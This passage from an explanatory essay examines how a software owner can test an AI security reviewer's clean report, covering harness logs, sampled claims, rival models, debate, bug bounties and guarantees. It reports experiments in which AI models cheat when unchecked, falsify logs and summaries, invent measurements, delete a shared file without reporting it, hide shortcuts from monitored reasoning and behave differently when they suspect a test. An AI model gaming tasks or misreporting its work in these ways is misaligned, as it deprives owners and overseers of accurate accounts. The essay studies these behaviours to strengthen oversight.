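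The invoice rule is a good candidate for a proof, because it is short and the owner knows better than any AI who should see an invoice. The definition of what each company "may see" is harder to get right than the notation. All three conditions depend on that definition, so a mistake in it could make the proof worthless. For example, if the definition lets staff see every invoice, and "staff" includes customers' own employees, the flawed program would pass.

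The owner can test the definition without reading any code. The AI could turn it into questions for the owner, such as "May an employee of company A open a bill from company B to company C?" The owner could also have someone put the invoice flaw back into a copy of the program. If the AI can still prove the rule for that copy, the rule is wrong.

A good specification also lasts longer than a review. Bhargavan's team reruns its proofs after every code change and accepts the change only if the proofs still pass. The invoicing owner could do the same after every update, whereas a clean report covers only the version that the AI read.

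A specification is much harder to judge when correct behaviour is as complicated as the program. Curl handles more than two dozen protocols and thousands of combinations of options, so a full description of what it should do might be as hard to check as its code. A narrower rule, such as "the program never reads memory it has freed", would be easier for the owner to judge because it is the same for every program and experts have already worked out how to state it.

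Nobody can write a specification for "no serious flaws", because it would have to cover kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of. For example, Google's picture-cropping tool, Markup, would have failed a one-line rule that the saved file must not depend on the part the user cropped out. That rule is easy to understand and judge, but somebody would have had to think of it before 2023.

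## How can the requester tell that the reviewer really looked?

A proof can settle whether the code follows the rule about invoice 1043, but nobody can write a specification for "no serious flaws", so the owner depends on the AI's search for everything else. If the AI reports "I reviewed the code and found no serious vulnerabilities", the owner can't tell from that sentence whether it  carefully searched all 40,000 lines, skimmed a few files, or noticed the invoice flaw and left it out.

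### Why a miss goes unpunished

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose the task is to review a program whose flaws nobody knows.

1. If the model reports a flaw, the grader can run the reproducer and reward a real find.
2. If the reproducer doesn't work, the grader can deduct points for a false alarm.
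3. If the model misses a flaw, the grader doesn't notice.
4. A long, careful search that finds nothing therefore earns the same score as no search at all.

The scoring also affects whether a model should report a flaw it is unsure about. If a confirmed flaw adds one point, a false alarm subtracts one and silence scores zero, reporting raises the expected score only when the flaw is more than 50% likely to be real. The model then scores best by leaving out a flaw that is 40% likely. If the grader knows about the flaws and also deducts a point for each miss, the threshold falls to 33%, and the model scores best by reporting that same flaw. In general, with a reward a for a confirmed flaw, a penalty b for a false alarm and a penalty m for a miss, the threshold is b/(a + b + m).

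Something similar can happen when people use the model. The owner wants to open in a week and will be pleased with a clean report. A false alarm wastes an afternoon, and the owner will remember that the review caused it. A missed flaw may not be found for months, if ever, and the owner may not connect it with the review.

There are two good objections to this argument. First, awarding points for confirmed flaws also gives a model a reason to search hard, and a model that found 271 flaws in Firefox was evidently searching. The argument therefore applies mainly once a reviewer is unlikely to find anything more. Second, developers can train models on old versions of programs whose flaws are now known, so that the grader can penalize misses. An outsider usually can't tell how much of a model's training was like that.

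| Part of the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A grader can confirm a reported flaw but can't see an unknown one that the model missed | True without any experiment |
| Models take some shortcuts only when nothing will catch them | Experiments on a few models, in programming tasks and puzzles |
| Models say they checked things that they didn't check | Experiments on many models, mostly in programming tasks |
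| Models leave out security flaws they have noticed, because reporting them doesn't pay | Conjecture |
| Training on confirmed flaws makes clean reports lazier | Conjecture |

### Shortcuts and misleading reports

*why do models task game* describes an experiment in which researchers asked the model DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a chart appear in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked, and to mark the work as ready only if it succeeded. The automatic test of speed and appearance was switched off, and the instructions mentioned this. In one run, the model met the time limit by spoiling the chart's colours, noted in its reasoning that nothing would catch this, and marked the work as ready.

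The researchers then reran the end of that attempt many times. The cheating stopped when a message announced that the test was back on, but continued much as before when the message said the test was still off. So the missing test caused the cheating, although cheating of this kind was rare to begin with, occurring in 2 of 77 runs.

Checks don't always deter. In another run, the computer was overloaded and the timings were erratic. The model calculated, optimistically, that the chart would be fast enough on a quieter machine, and marked the work as ready. It did the same in 73 of 96 reruns, and in 55 of 57 when it was told that the test was back on. A threat of checking may stop a reviewer from hiding something, but it won't do much about a reviewer that has wrongly concluded that the code is fine.

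Another experiment comes closer to the case of a reviewer that sees a flaw and leaves it out of its report. GPT-OSS-120B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, had to correct the errors in a program and set up an automatic check that would block new ones. The researchers took runs in which the model had avoided the work and asked it whether the task was complete and correct. In 92% of cases, its reasoning included an acknowledgment that the task was not, but only 33% of its answers did.

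Models also overstate what they have done. After the run with erratic timings, DeepSeek v4 Pro's write-up contained invented measurements in 38 of 100 reruns. When it had to supply a screenshot and couldn't take one, it made a mock-up, and in 22 of 175 runs it didn't tell the user. The reasoning before such reports usually contained no plan to deceive, and a typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done."

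The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, which are closer to code review. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or broke the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and most didn't admit it when asked.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios use 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte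 file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table combines Gray Swan's page with further results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
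| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model clearly matters, but these rates depend heavily on the scenarios. Gray Swan's figures for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are equal, but on a different benchmark, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The post, which peralice calls very tentative, also shows how easily a reader can miss cheating. When an automatic grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, peralice at first blamed the grader, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. The numbers in that account turned out to differ from those in the code.

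### Silence and suspicion

Training can make shortcuts harder to see without making them rarer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

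This was a small run that didn't produce any released model, but penalising what the model wrote did change what it wrote. Penalising a security reviewer for doubtful findings could similarly lead it to report fewer doubts without searching any better, though this is a guess.

A model may also behave differently when the prompt suggests a test. In one of peralice's trap tasks, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

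Current models often have this suspicion without any such line. In AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. Considering the possibility need not change the model's behavior. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to Anthropic's own audits of the model, where investigators used tools that read its internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, they connected awareness of a test with a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect.

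If an AI reviewer searches harder when a review looks like a test, a recall figure based on planted flaws may overstate how many flaws the reviewer would find in a real review, such as the owner's a week before launch. Making the planted flaws look natural would help, as would using them in real reviews without announcing it.

These studies show that some current models leave things out of their reports and claim checks they didn't make, so the owner can't treat a model's account of its search as a record of what it did. But none of the studies measured clean security reports. They tested charts, puzzles, file stores and break-in exercises, and a model that invents a timing for a chart may still read every line of an invoicing service.

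### What a record of the search shows

The harness can keep a better record because the model opens every file and runs every tool through it. Suppose the log for the invoicing service shows that the model opened 212 of 260 files, ran the program's tests twice, and proposed 31 possible flaws but later rejected all of them. The owner can learn several things from the log without understanding the code.

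The log lists the 48 files that the model never opened. If the payments code is in those files, the clean report doesn't cover payments. A log like this would have shown that GLM-5.3, in Echo's test, never opened the part of the code that contained a serious flaw. The amount of text the model read also limits how much of the program it can have reviewed. Models read text in fragments called tokens. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, a program of 40,000 lines takes about 400,000, so a review that read only 50,000 can't have covered more than about an eighth of the program.

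The 31 rejected ideas are probably the most useful part. Each comes with a place and a reason, such as "invoice lookup: safe, because only staff can call it". A programmer can check that reason in minutes, and may notice that "staff" includes customers' employees. The rejections are worth checking because Galea Curmi and Wilde found that more than half of the reports their models had rejected were real defects. An empty list of rejections for a program of this size would be suspicious.

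It matters who keeps the record. In another experiment from *why do models task game*, GPT-OSS-120B had to find a secret number using 15 unreliable hints. The rules forbade any other method, but the model could open the file that contained the answer, and it cheated in 41 of 98 runs. The researchers then changed what the model was told about the grading:

- When a grader would inspect a log of guesses that the model could edit, it cheated in 45 of 94 runs and put false entries in the log in 26 of those 45.
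- When a grader would read the model's own summary of its method, it cheated in 50 of 89 runs. In 46 of the 50, the summary described a legitimate search and left out the secret file.
- When a grader would review every command the model had run, cheating dropped significantly.

If the reviewer writes its own coverage section, that section is like the editable log or the summary. The owner should ask for the harness's log and tell the reviewer in advance that somebody will read all of it.

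Somebody then has to read the record, and that search can miss things too. The AI Security Institute used a language model to search its agents' records, and it calls its counts of cheating lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases. NIST searched old records for cheating in a similar way and had people check every hit, but it also warns that the search may have missed some. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is more encouraging. It has 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. No agent in the listed incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear on the list.

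Records can include the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that a monitor that read the reasoning caught cheating much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Google's accidental experiment shows how training can weaken that advantage. The AI Security Institute wrote in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are getting weaker.

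Even a complete and accurate log shows only that invoices.py entered the model's input at a certain time, not that the model read it attentively. A model can process the line that looks up invoice 1043 and still not notice that a check is missing. In one test, GPT-5.5 missed a third of the flaws even when the researchers had pointed it to the right file.

The owner can test to a limited extent whether the reviewer read carefully by asking questions that a skimmer would get wrong. In one of the task-gaming experiments, a model had to say which time limit a scheduled job would use. The first file suggested a plausible answer, but the correct one depended on a chain of other files, each leading to the next. Gemini 3.5 Flash still followed the chain when it was 100 files long. Yet the same model described unfinished work in glowing terms in the chart task, so a reviewer's care on one question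 is weak evidence that it was careful elsewhere.

### Four hundred small claims

The owner can't check a claim as broad as "The service has no serious flaws." A better remedy is to ask the reviewer to replace part of it with many claims about individual places in the service, each of which somebody can check.

In the invoicing service, an entry point is any way a request can read or change a record. Each of the 60 web addresses may have several, such as view, edit, delete, export and search, and imports and scheduled jobs add more. There might be 400 in total. For each one, the reviewer states which check protects it and where the check is. Entry 217 might read: "Download a receipt. Line 88 of receipts.py compares the receipt's company with the user's company before it opens the file."

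A programmer can look at line 88, then log in as company A and ask for company B's receipt. If each check takes five minutes, checking all 400 entries would take more than 33 hours, but checking 60 would take five hours. The owner could hire a freelance programmer for a day to check the 60.

The helper must pick the 60 at random, after the reviewer has handed over the finished list. If the reviewer knew which entries the helper would look at, it could take care over those alone. If all 60 claims hold, the rule of three puts the share of wrong claims below about 3/60, or 5%, with 95% confidence. Up to about 20 of the 400 entry points may therefore be unchecked in effect. (If 20 claims were wrong, a random 60 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time.)

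The sample is much better at exposing a careless reviewer than at finding a single flaw. If the reviewer had made up 40 of the 400 claims, the sample would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing them all. But if the only wrong claim is an honest mistake about the invoice flaw, the helper has a 15% chance of picking it. To have a 95% chance, the helper would have to check 380 claims.

The owner can therefore divide the work by how much harm each entry could do. Suppose 40 of the entry points give access to bills or payments, and the helper checks all of them, so that none is left to chance. The helper spreads the remaining 20 checks at random over the other 360 entries, which leaves up to about 15% of those, or 54 entries, in doubt. For a service whose main danger is leaked bills, this split is probably the better use of the day.

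If one of the 60 claims is wrong, the limit rises from about 20 bad entries to about 30. The owner should find out why the claim was wrong before fixing it. A wrong line number is a minor error, but if the claim cites a check that doesn't exist, the reviewer should redo the whole list.

Even if every sampled claim is true, the reviewer may have left an entry point off the list, and sampling from the list can't reveal that. The helper also has to pick places in the code that read from the database and check whether they are on the list. Most web frameworks can print every address that a program answers, and the owner can compare this with the reviewer's list.

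The other weakness is that a reviewer can make true claims and still reach a wrong conclusion. In Liu and Gao's early experiments, the model's statements about single places in the code were almost always correct. When it reasoned about short Python programs, none of its 337 statements about their structure was wrong. Yet it judged only 10 of the 30 pairs in their pilot correctly. Its errors were omissions and bad judgements, so a helper who checked a sample of its statements about single places would have found almost nothing wrong.

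The reviewer's claims have to leave as little as possible to judgement. "Line 88 checks permissions" can be true even if the check lets in the wrong people. "A user from company A who asks for company B's receipt gets a refusal" is harder to get right by accident. If that holds for every entry point and every kind of account, it follows without further judgement that these requests don't leak receipts. These claims still don't cover flaws in the libraries or the cloud storage.

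Asking for the list after an open search is also safer than asking for it instead of one, because the checklist in Liu and Gao's pilot made the model label more functions as safe.

### The person who checks

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on an automatic aid more than they should. The research, which Liu and Gao summarise, distinguishes two kinds of error. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice. In errors of omission, they overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it, which is the risk with a clean report.

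A systematic review of computer advice to doctors found that incorrect advice led to errors of commission. How the advice was presented and how much effort people put into checking it both affected the result.

If the requester asks the AI to explain why the code is safe, the explanation can make them rely on the AI more, even when it is wrong. More recent work on AI assistants found that fluent help made people feel they understood a subject when they had learned the least. The May report on curl included such an explanation, crediting curl's "systematic" defences, and a reader had to know C well to see the gap in it.

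Explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This favours the list of 400 claims over a page of reasons, because a requester can look at line 88 far more easily than they can review the service. Judging whether curl's defences are "systematic" takes nearly as much skill as reviewing curl.

The helper may also get careless. After 50 correct entries, most people will glance at the next one and tick it. In several experiments, people relied less on an AI when they had to make their own decision before seeing its answer. So before reading the reviewer's claim about entry 217, the helper could write down who should have access to it and find the check in the code. This takes longer, so the day's work may cover 30 entries instead of 60, and the upper limit on the error rate after a perfect result would double to about 10%.

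The owner can also measure how often the helper catches false claims by having someone mix ten of them in with the 60 real ones. If the helper catches seven, 60 passes count as only about 42, and the limit rises from 5% to about 7%, or nearly 30 of the 400 entry points. Ten false claims are too few for a precise estimate, so the true catch rate could be as low as 35%. In that case, 60 passes would count as about 21, leaving up to 57 entry points in doubt.

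## Can rival reviewers, rewards or guarantees test a clean report?

A freelance helper who checks 60 claims for a day's pay gains nothing by finding a false one. Someone who profits from finding a mistake in the clean report would probably look harder. The owner could have a second AI try to prove the first one wrong, offer a reward for any serious flaw, or ask the reviewer to pay if the report turns out to be wrong.

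### Agreement among several models

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human reviewers for most software changes. An agent may silently approve code it has misjudged, so Monperrus proposes running several agents, perhaps built on different models, and accepting the code only if they all agree.

The value of a clean report from several reviewers depends on what they have to agree on. Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of flaws and miss flaws independently. If both must clear the code, only the 9% of flaws that both miss get through. If both must report a flaw before it counts, 51% get through. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a group of ten small models that needed six votes to report a flaw. The rule reduced false alarms but made the group miss more flaws than most of its members did alone. An owner who wants a trustworthy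 clean report should let any single reviewer block it.

Even then, the 9% depends on independence, and it rises to 30% if both reviewers miss the same flaws. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the reviewers miss flaws at rates p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a flaw with probability

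p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two reviewers with 70% recall both miss a flaw with probability 0.09 + 0.21ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 freely downloadable models judge whether statements were true or false. When the researchers read the judgments from the models' internal activity, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Nobody knows whether these figures hold for code review, but the table uses them to repeat the earlier calculation for the owner who began with a 60% chance of a serious flaw. Each reviewer again clears 90% of sound programs, and their false alarms are assumed to be as correlated as their misses.

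| Correlation | Both miss the flaw | Chance of a flaw after two clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 14% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 14% | 21% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 17% | 23% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 30% | 33% |

Choosing a second model from another family therefore helps only a little. In the experiment, too, pairing models across families had a small and inconsistent effect on how often both accepted the same false statement. It helps more to choose a better second model. With a correlation of 0.36, a second reviewer with 85% recall would bring the joint miss rate down to 10%.

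### Flaws that every model missed

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models miss the same vulnerabilities in real code. They collected 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL, and gave each change to eight leading models. The models' recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. The middle column below shows the product of the models' separate miss rates.

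| Reviewers | Flaws all would miss if independent | Flaws all did miss |
|---|---|---|
| Best three | 3.5 | 27 |
| Best four | 0.9 | 24 |
| All eight | 0.05 | 23 |

The last four models together found one flaw that the best four had missed. Yang and colleagues can't tell why the models missed so many of the same flaws. Some flaws may be hard to find, the models may have learned from the same data, or the AI judge that graded their answers may have been too strict.

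Models that missed the same flaw usually still reported something, though. In 68% of misses, the model reported the wrong problem in the right file, and none of the 23 flawed changes got an empty report from all eight models. Eight empty reports would therefore be good evidence that a change is sound, but an owner would hardly ever get them, even for sound code. GLM 5.3 alone reported something in 97% of the changes after the known flaw had been repaired.

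In the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 returned an empty report for 2% of the flawed changes and 15% of the repaired ones, so an empty report from it cuts the odds of the known flaw to about a seventh of what they were before. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex Security plugin, returned an empty report for 27% of the flawed changes and 46% of the repaired ones, which cuts the odds only to about six tenths. These models had a short change to examine, and a 40,000-line service has many more places where they could miss a flaw.

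In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) did test whole programs, though for ordinary bugs. They took 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed in 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects, ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and compared it with other models. The other models found 87% of the bugs that Luna found every time, but only 5% of those it never found. In Echo's test, by contrast, most issues appeared in only one model's list. The two results are compatible, because models can report different flaws from a large pool and still miss most of the same ones.

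Reviewers can also agree because none of them did much work. When Paina and colleagues asked an agent to audit a whole project in one session, it found under 1% of the bugs. Giving each small group of files its own session raised recall roughly tenfold. Two models that are each asked "Is it safe to launch?" in one session could both report no bugs just because each had to cover the whole project at once.

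More reviewers also raise more false alarms, so unanimous approval becomes rarer but not necessarily more informative. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), one model read short Python functions eight times, and at least one reading flagged 30% of the defective functions and 16% of the correct ones. With twenty readings by models from three families, those figures rose to 48% and 36%. By the owner's formula, eight clean readings multiply the odds of a defect by 0.83, and twenty multiply them by 0.81.

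Most of the defects that all three families missed involved behaviour that the written description had not specified. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) similarly found in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* that when agents wrote 48 versions of one program, many shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Letting three versions vote still cut the average number of failures by two thirds. For the invoicing owner, the easiest way to make two reviews more useful may be to write down exactly who counts as "staff" before either begins, because otherwise both models may make the same guess.

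### Paying one AI to prove another wrong

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to train AI on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs compete in a zero-sum debate, and a person decides who won.

Suppose Alice, an AI, claims that the invoicing service has no serious flaw, and Bob, another AI, wins by showing one. Bob says that a customer can read invoice 1043. Alice points to line 88, which checks the visitor's permissions. Bob replies that line 88 lets in anyone marked "staff", and that customers' own employees are marked that way too. The owner logs in as such an employee, asks for the invoice and sees who is right, without anyone having to explain the other 39,999 lines.

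In theory, a judge who can only do quick checks, helped by one AI that supplies evidence, can settle the questions in NP, where every "yes" has a short certificate. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These include whether a program is free of a precisely defined flaw on all inputs up to a given length, even though there may be no short certificate that it is.

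Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many numbers below 10^100 are prime, which nobody could check by counting. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then divides that half, and so on. After about 330 rounds they disagree about a single number, which a computer can test quickly.

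The result assumes perfect play, so Bob always finds the error if there is one. Real debates depend on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues hope is true but call an empirical question. In their small experiment, an AI judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Letting debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Bob's silence is therefore evidence only to the extent that he could find a flaw and would report it. If he would find a serious flaw 80% of the time, and report what he found 75% of the time, his silence is worth as much as a review with 60% recall. An ordinary second reviewer may lack the reason to speak that debate training gives Bob, and it may also refuse. Paina and colleagues wanted AI judges to demonstrate reported bugs, but found that GPT-5.6 Sol often declined because of its cybersecurity safeguards. A refusal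 looks the same as a clean report if the harness records it as an empty list. The owner can test for this by giving Bob a copy of the service with a planted flaw.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

Even a willing opponent may be unable to find the flaw in an argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what researchers call obfuscated arguments. Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into, say, 400 smaller ones. Bob knows that at least one must be false, but finding it would take more computing than either of them has. If he challenges one at random, he will probably pick a true one and lose.

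In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge. For the invoicing service, Alice would have to document why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

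*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later scheme that keeps the argument short. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If nobody can find the false step, Alice can't show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and her claim fails. An honest Bob can therefore win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does.

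An honest Alice isn't as well protected. She wins only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the answer. (The researchers have corrected the first version of the theorem, which defined stability wrongly.) A clean report seems unlikely to meet this condition, because it may rest on 400 claims that must all be true. If Bob gives each claim an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is under 2%, as with the 400 program parts earlier. Alice may be right about every claim and still lose, because Bob is off by only one percentage point on each. She would do better if a leak required two separate protections to fail, since a small doubt about either would then matter less. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical work on this condition.

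Experiments suggest that simpler arrangements provide much of the benefit. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic puzzles while a weaker one judged the answers. In one condition the solver argued its own case, and in the other a critic could agree or disagree. The critic improved verdicts in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers.

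In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing from a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the owner probably needs only one capable critic and a reproducer to run.

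### What an unclaimed bounty reveals

In a bug bounty, the owner invites anyone to take the opponent's role and promises, for example, $1,000 for the first report of each serious flaw. In 2002 the economist and computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed using such rewards to measure security. If nobody claims the reward, finding a flaw presumably costs more than the reward is worth.

Someone who searches only for money will search if q × B exceeds k, where q is the chance of finding a flaw, B the bounty and k the cost of a search. In Echo's test, according to Mitchell, the search cost about $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Claude Mythos. At a $1,000 bounty, a $303 search pays only if the chance of finding a flaw is above 30%, but a $22 search pays above 2.2%. Cheaper AI searches therefore make an unclaimed bounty more informative, since more people have a reason to try,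 but they also reduce attackers' costs by the same amount.

A finding costs more than the model's time. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also counts the costs of confirming a flaw, removing duplicates and showing that the flaw matters, and warns that none of these costs sets the flaw's market price. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found that legitimate bounties were no higher than exploit prices on a Russian underground market. A bounty may go unclaimed because the finder sold the flaw elsewhere or used it.

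A large bounty is also ambiguous evidence of security. A confident owner can afford to offer a lot because a payout is unlikely. But *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) presents a model in which the most profitable bounty for severe flaws rises with the chance that such flaws remain, so a worried company should offer more too. A customer learns more from how many capable people searched than from the size of the bounty.

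Fewer bounty hunters may now be searching for flaws. People used cheap AI to produce so many worthless reports that bounty programmes began to restrict submissions. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists deposits, limits on the number of reports, and demands for a working demonstration. The programme for Node.js, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, shut out people with no track record. These restrictions don't affect attackers, because they don't submit reports.

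Oyama and colleagues modelled the effect of stricter rules. In their main example, the number of expert searchers falls from about 26 to nine. Each of the nine searches harder, but total searching falls and attackers find more flaws first. The rules can still save a company money if handling reports is expensive enough. But an outsider who sees no claims should take less comfort from a programme with nine searchers than from one with 26.

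Curl paid bounties from 2019 until January 2026, when it stopped because of a flood of AI-generated reports. In that time, nobody claimed a bounty for the connection flaw from 2001. The high-severity flaw that Anthropic's scanner found in September was in the code for about the last year of the programme. After the bounties ended, researchers found dozens of flaws. Better tools and the wish for credit evidently mattered more than the bounty had.

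A bounty for the invoicing service would be even weaker unless people heard about it. The owner would also have to let strangers attack a copy of the service containing invented customers, and decide whether to show them the code.

### Audited code that was robbed

Anyone who finds the right flaw in a smart contract can take the money it holds, which acts as a natural bounty. Euler Finance ran a lending service on smart contracts. Six firms had reviewed its code in ten audits over two years, and Euler offered up to $1 million for reporting a serious flaw. On 13 March 2023, an attacker took about $197 million.

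The flaw was in a function, added in 2022, that let users donate their deposits to Euler's reserves. It didn't check whether a user who donated could still cover their debts. The attacker borrowed heavily, donated enough to make the account insolvent, and used a second account to buy its remaining assets at a discount. One of the auditors had reviewed this function. It had been in use for about eight months before the attack, and in that time nobody claimed the $1 million reward or took the much larger sum in the contracts. The attacker later returned nearly all of the money that could be recovered.

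On 3 November 2025, attackers used a rounding error to take about $128 million from Balancer, a trading service. Several well-known firms, including Trail of Bits and OpenZeppelin, had audited its code. *THEO hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the crypto project THEO had passed audits by three firms before someone created 19 million tokens in October 2026. The suspected route was a bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains, so it matters whether the audits covered the bridge.

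These cases can't show how often audits fail, because audited contracts that nobody robs don't make the news. Euler does show that people with strong incentives to find a flaw can still fail to think of the right attack. Several reviews missed the flaw, and for months nobody claimed the bounty or stole the nearly $200 million at stake.

### Why a costly promise can inform

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market suffers when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was the used-car market, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Security reviews have the same problem, because careful and careless reviewers can deliver the same clean report.

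Suppose a careful review costs the reviewer $5,000 and is worth $8,000 to the owner, while a careless one costs $50 and is worth nothing. If half the reviewers are careless and the owner can't tell which, a review is worth $4,000 to the owner on average. Careful reviewers can't work for that, so they leave, and only careless ones remain.

A guarantee can separate careful reviewers from careless ones. Suppose a careful reviewer's clean reports are wrong 5% of the time and a careless reviewer's are wrong 40% of the time. Both charge $7,000 and promise to pay $20,000 if a serious flaw comes to light within a year.

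| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Cost of the review | $5,000 | $50 |
| Expected payout | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected profit | $1,000 | −$1,050 |

Only the careful reviewer can afford the promise, so the offer gives the owner evidence of care before any flaw appears. With these figures, this works for payouts between about $17,400 and $40,000. Below that range careless reviewers profit too, and above it even careful ones lose money.

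The table assumes that every missed flaw comes to light. If only one in ten does, the careless reviewer's expected payout falls to $800 and the promise becomes profitable for every reviewer. This is a serious weakness for an obscure service. The owner could ask for a contract that also pays if a later review finds a serious flaw in the version the first reviewer cleared. The owner and the reviewer would need to agree in advance on what "serious" means and who decides.

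Some crypto auditors do sell such promises. Sherlock, which had arranged the audit of Euler's faulty function and also sold coverage to Euler, approved a $4.5 million claim after the theft. That was a significant sum for Sherlock, but about 2% of what the attacker took. A guarantee can be evidence that the reviewer was confident while covering little of the customer's loss.

### What AI companies and insurers promise

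In their 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI and Anthropic provided their services "as is", gave no warranty that the output was accurate, and generally capped their liability at $100 or several months' fees, whichever was more. An owner on a $20 subscription could hope to recover a few hundred dollars at most. A company would risk so little by accepting that liability for a careless review that its acceptance is not evidence of a careful one. A company that sells dedicated security reviews can agree to different terms, so it is worth asking.

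A vendor's refusal to guarantee its AI reviews doesn't prove that the reviews are bad. A human firm that misses a flaw in one client's code owes one payout. An AI model that doesn't recognise a particular mistake may have cleared it in 10,000 services, and one published attack could then set off 10,000 claims in a week. Shared blind spots make the models' mistakes hard to insure, just as they make agreement among models weaker evidence that code is safe.

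An insurer that charged an owner less because of a clean report from a particular reviewer would be betting its own money that such reports go with fewer break-ins. A policy sold at the standard price gives no evidence of this. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for AI tools that perform below expectations. The policy could pay out, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy dropped from 95% to 85%. Similar cover for reviewers would insure a measured recall, which is easier to price than a promise that a particular service has no flaws.

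### What EU law requires

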